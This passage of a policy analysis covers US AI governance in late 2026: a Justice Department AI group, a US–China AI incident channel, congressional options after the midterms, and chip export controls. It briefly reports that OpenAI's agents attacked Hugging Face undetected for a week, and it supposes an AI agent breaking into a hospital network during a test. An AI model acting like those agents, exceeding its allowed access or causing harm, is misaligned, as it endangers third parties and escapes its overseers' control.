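- coordinate the department's own civil lawsuits over AI, taking in the work of the task force that Attorney General Pam Bondi announced in January 2026
- write guidance on prosecutions and companies' compliance, and advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation"

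The earlier task force exists to challenge state AI laws, so one group will now coordinate both prosecutions for AI misuse and lawsuits against states that regulate AI. At the group's request, prosecutors should notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. The National Law Review expects this to slow investigations somewhat and to give companies' lawyers another place to make their case.

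The memorandum concentrates on foreign states, criminal organisations, fraud and other unlawful conduct, and accidents fit less well. The main federal law against hacking generally requires a person to have knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer without permission. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network during a badly designed test, prosecutors may find no employee who meant it to happen. The hospital could sue for negligence, but a court would have to decide what precautions a careful developer would have taken. Legal experts have warned that neither anti-hacking nor product liability laws were written with AI models in mind, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*.

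On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day. The governments planned another exchange by November.

A working channel could reduce the danger of instability that Jim Mitre described to the Senate in 2025. If American AI agents attacked a Chinese company, officials in Beijing could ask whether anyone had ordered the attack before deciding how to respond. American officials could give a useful answer only if they knew what had happened, and they might not find out quickly enough. OpenAI took at least a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

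### Company responsibility or binding rules

Part of the administration's case is that AI companies should answer for their products under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Axios that people at the laboratories "have to accept responsibility", according to Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) had already ruled out using Trump's June order on frontier models to require licences or government clearance. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI for hacking and other crimes.

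The second part is that leading the world in AI makes the country safer. "The risk of not being first is high", Clayton said. He argued that falling behind would increase the dangers from adversaries, including dangers nobody has identified yet. According to MeriTalk, Kupor added that adversaries would carry on if the United States slowed down.

A lead in AI could give American defenders time to find and fix software flaws before a rival's model can exploit them. It offers much less protection against American AI companies' own mistakes. American models caused the damage in the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026.

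Kupor accepts that self-reporting is not enough. He suggests that outside auditors report to company boards, while officials can still check compliance and take enforcement action. But officials would need a legal right to see a company's records if it refused to show them. Clayton expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue and has cited risk management at the SEC and the Federal Reserve as a model. Both agencies talk to the companies they oversee, but Congress also gave them powers to demand information and impose penalties, so these examples support his critics more than him.

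Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that only strong liability, regulation and a change to the race between companies would reduce the risks. He blames that race for unsafe decisions by developers, and says the American people bear the consequences. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the task force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer, also a Democrat, questioned whether the task force would be more than public relations.

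The accord's advantage is speed. Participating companies could have auditors by January, whereas the first assessments by licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act might not begin until mid-2028. The voluntary audits could also show lawmakers which checks are practical before they write any into law, but only if the companies share enough of the results.

### What voters decided

Early reports of the 3 November election results differ because states were still counting votes. By 5 November, Democrats had won at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats, with 25 House races undecided. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December they had 56 of the 100 Senate seats and led in the House by at least 259 to 173, which leaves three of the 435 House seats unaccounted for.

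With these majorities, Democrats need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto if every member votes. They need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, the Senate's usual means of blocking a bill. An AI bill could therefore pass Congress with modest Republican support and still be stopped by a veto.

Democrats also gained six more governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues think states may act faster than Congress. If they do, federal preemption matters more, because a weak federal law could override stronger state protections.

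In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. The question combined two subjects, so a voter whose electricity bill had risen because of a nearby data centre counts the same as one who fears a rogue AI system or has lost a job to a chatbot. The result also doesn't show how many people changed their vote. If those voters split evenly between the parties, AI could have mattered to all of them without changing who won any seat.

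Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. These are better evidence than a poll because they record real decisions on a specific question. But they provide little evidence about support for model testing or wage insurance, and people in places without a measure could not vote on one.

Other polls found that four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. They also found that 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly. Rob Wiblin cites these figures on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk. He nevertheless ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the swing against Republicans, so broad support for safety rules may not lead people to vote against senators who oppose them.

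### What Congress can do despite a veto

The new majority can hold hearings without Trump's signature. Committee chairs can subpoena documents and require executives to testify under oath, though companies can fight a subpoena in court. Wiblin suggests asking which models the companies are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish. The answers could fill some gaps in METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic, although committees would need to hear sensitive evidence in private.

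Democrats have also promised to investigate chip exports. Trump and Vice-President Vance pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive in November during a security scandal, and five Democratic senators want to know why. The oversight agenda also includes companies' disclosure of safety incidents, but the Nvidia affair could take up much of the committees' time.

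Some measures might win enough Republican votes to override a veto. Wiblin thinks the most likely are measures to stop the theft of model weights, tighten export controls and prosecute chip smugglers. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and kill switches. Republican senators including Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have pushed for action on AI, but a rule strong enough to slow the leading companies would need support from many more Republicans.

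Congress can also attach provisions to bills the president needs, especially those that fund the government or the armed forces. Wiblin sees more money for CAISI as the most obvious provision to add. Trump could still refuse to sign, as he did with the defence bill in his first term, but he would risk a shutdown or a fight with his own party. Congress can cut or forbid spending too, but that gives it limited influence over the Super Intelligence Force, which has no disclosed budget and whose leaders already have other government jobs.

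The Senate can question nominees for AI-related posts and reject them. Wiblin considers this the least important of the options. The task force's leaders already hold their offices, so senators would have to wait until Trump nominated someone new.

Wiblin doubts that any of this would be enough, because he wants Congress to slow development while models are near human level. He expects that only another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack would change Trump's mind or produce a majority big enough to overrule him. After such a shock, lawmakers who knew little about AI would write rules for an angry public, so he wants specialists to draft good legislation now.

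### Who will write the bills

House Democrats disagree about whether to create a select committee on AI. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker in January, would not rule one out. Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee with the House but lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

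A select committee could study jobs, military uses and companion chatbots together, which no existing committee can easily do. But the House often gives such panels no power to send bills to the floor. Without that power, the energy, labour and armed services committees would still have to write the laws, and a new panel might mainly add hearings. Jeffries could partly address the problem by naming one committee to lead and setting deadlines for the others to contribute.

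Members of both parties have started a smaller effort, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran will lead it, and more than two dozen representatives have joined. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to ask its contacts in industry and intelligence what happened and then advise Congress, but it cannot compel anyone to answer.

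Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. The new version would leave stricter state laws in place and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors. These changes address some objections to the first version, but losing Obernolte would make it harder to win the Republican votes needed to override a veto.

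Workers may get more attention from Congress than they do from the Super Intelligence Force. Warner has proposed a fund for retraining and for helping employers that keep their staff, with money from the tax treatment of data centres. He and the Republican Mike Rounds also want a commission to recommend ways to support workers as AI changes the job market. A commission is easier to pass than a benefit, but it would postpone the decision about who pays for that support.

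### Before January

Republicans control both chambers until the new Congress meets in January. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill from Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican, but it still had to consider amendments before a final vote. The bill would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from some costs of data centres. It deals with AI's effect on household bills rather than the risks of models.

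On 10 November, Senate Republicans also urged Congress to pass a party-line budget bill before January, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight. Such a bill can avoid a filibuster, but Senate rules largely confine it to taxes and spending, so it would be a poor way to create safety duties for AI developers. The firm thought the bill was increasingly unlikely to pass, because Republicans disagreed about its size and some departing members might not turn up to vote.

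The fiscal 2027 NDAA was a better prospect. The House passed its version in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version over total defence spending and the conflict with Iran. Staff began reconciling the two in September, and in mid-November the committee leaders hoped to produce a compromise within a couple of weeks. A vote was unlikely before December. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December, and some Democrats preferred a short extension so that they could negotiate once they held the majority.

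Supporters of tighter export controls want the final NDAA to limit chip sales to China. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them through foreign data centres. In November, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia said it had since stopped shipping its H200 to China.

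House Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries both support adding chip restrictions to the bill, but lawmakers were still circulating revised wording in November. A ban could reverse Trump's decision to allow H200 sales, depending on which chips it covered. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, was already unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't finish it before the session ends, and the new Democratic majority can then write its own.
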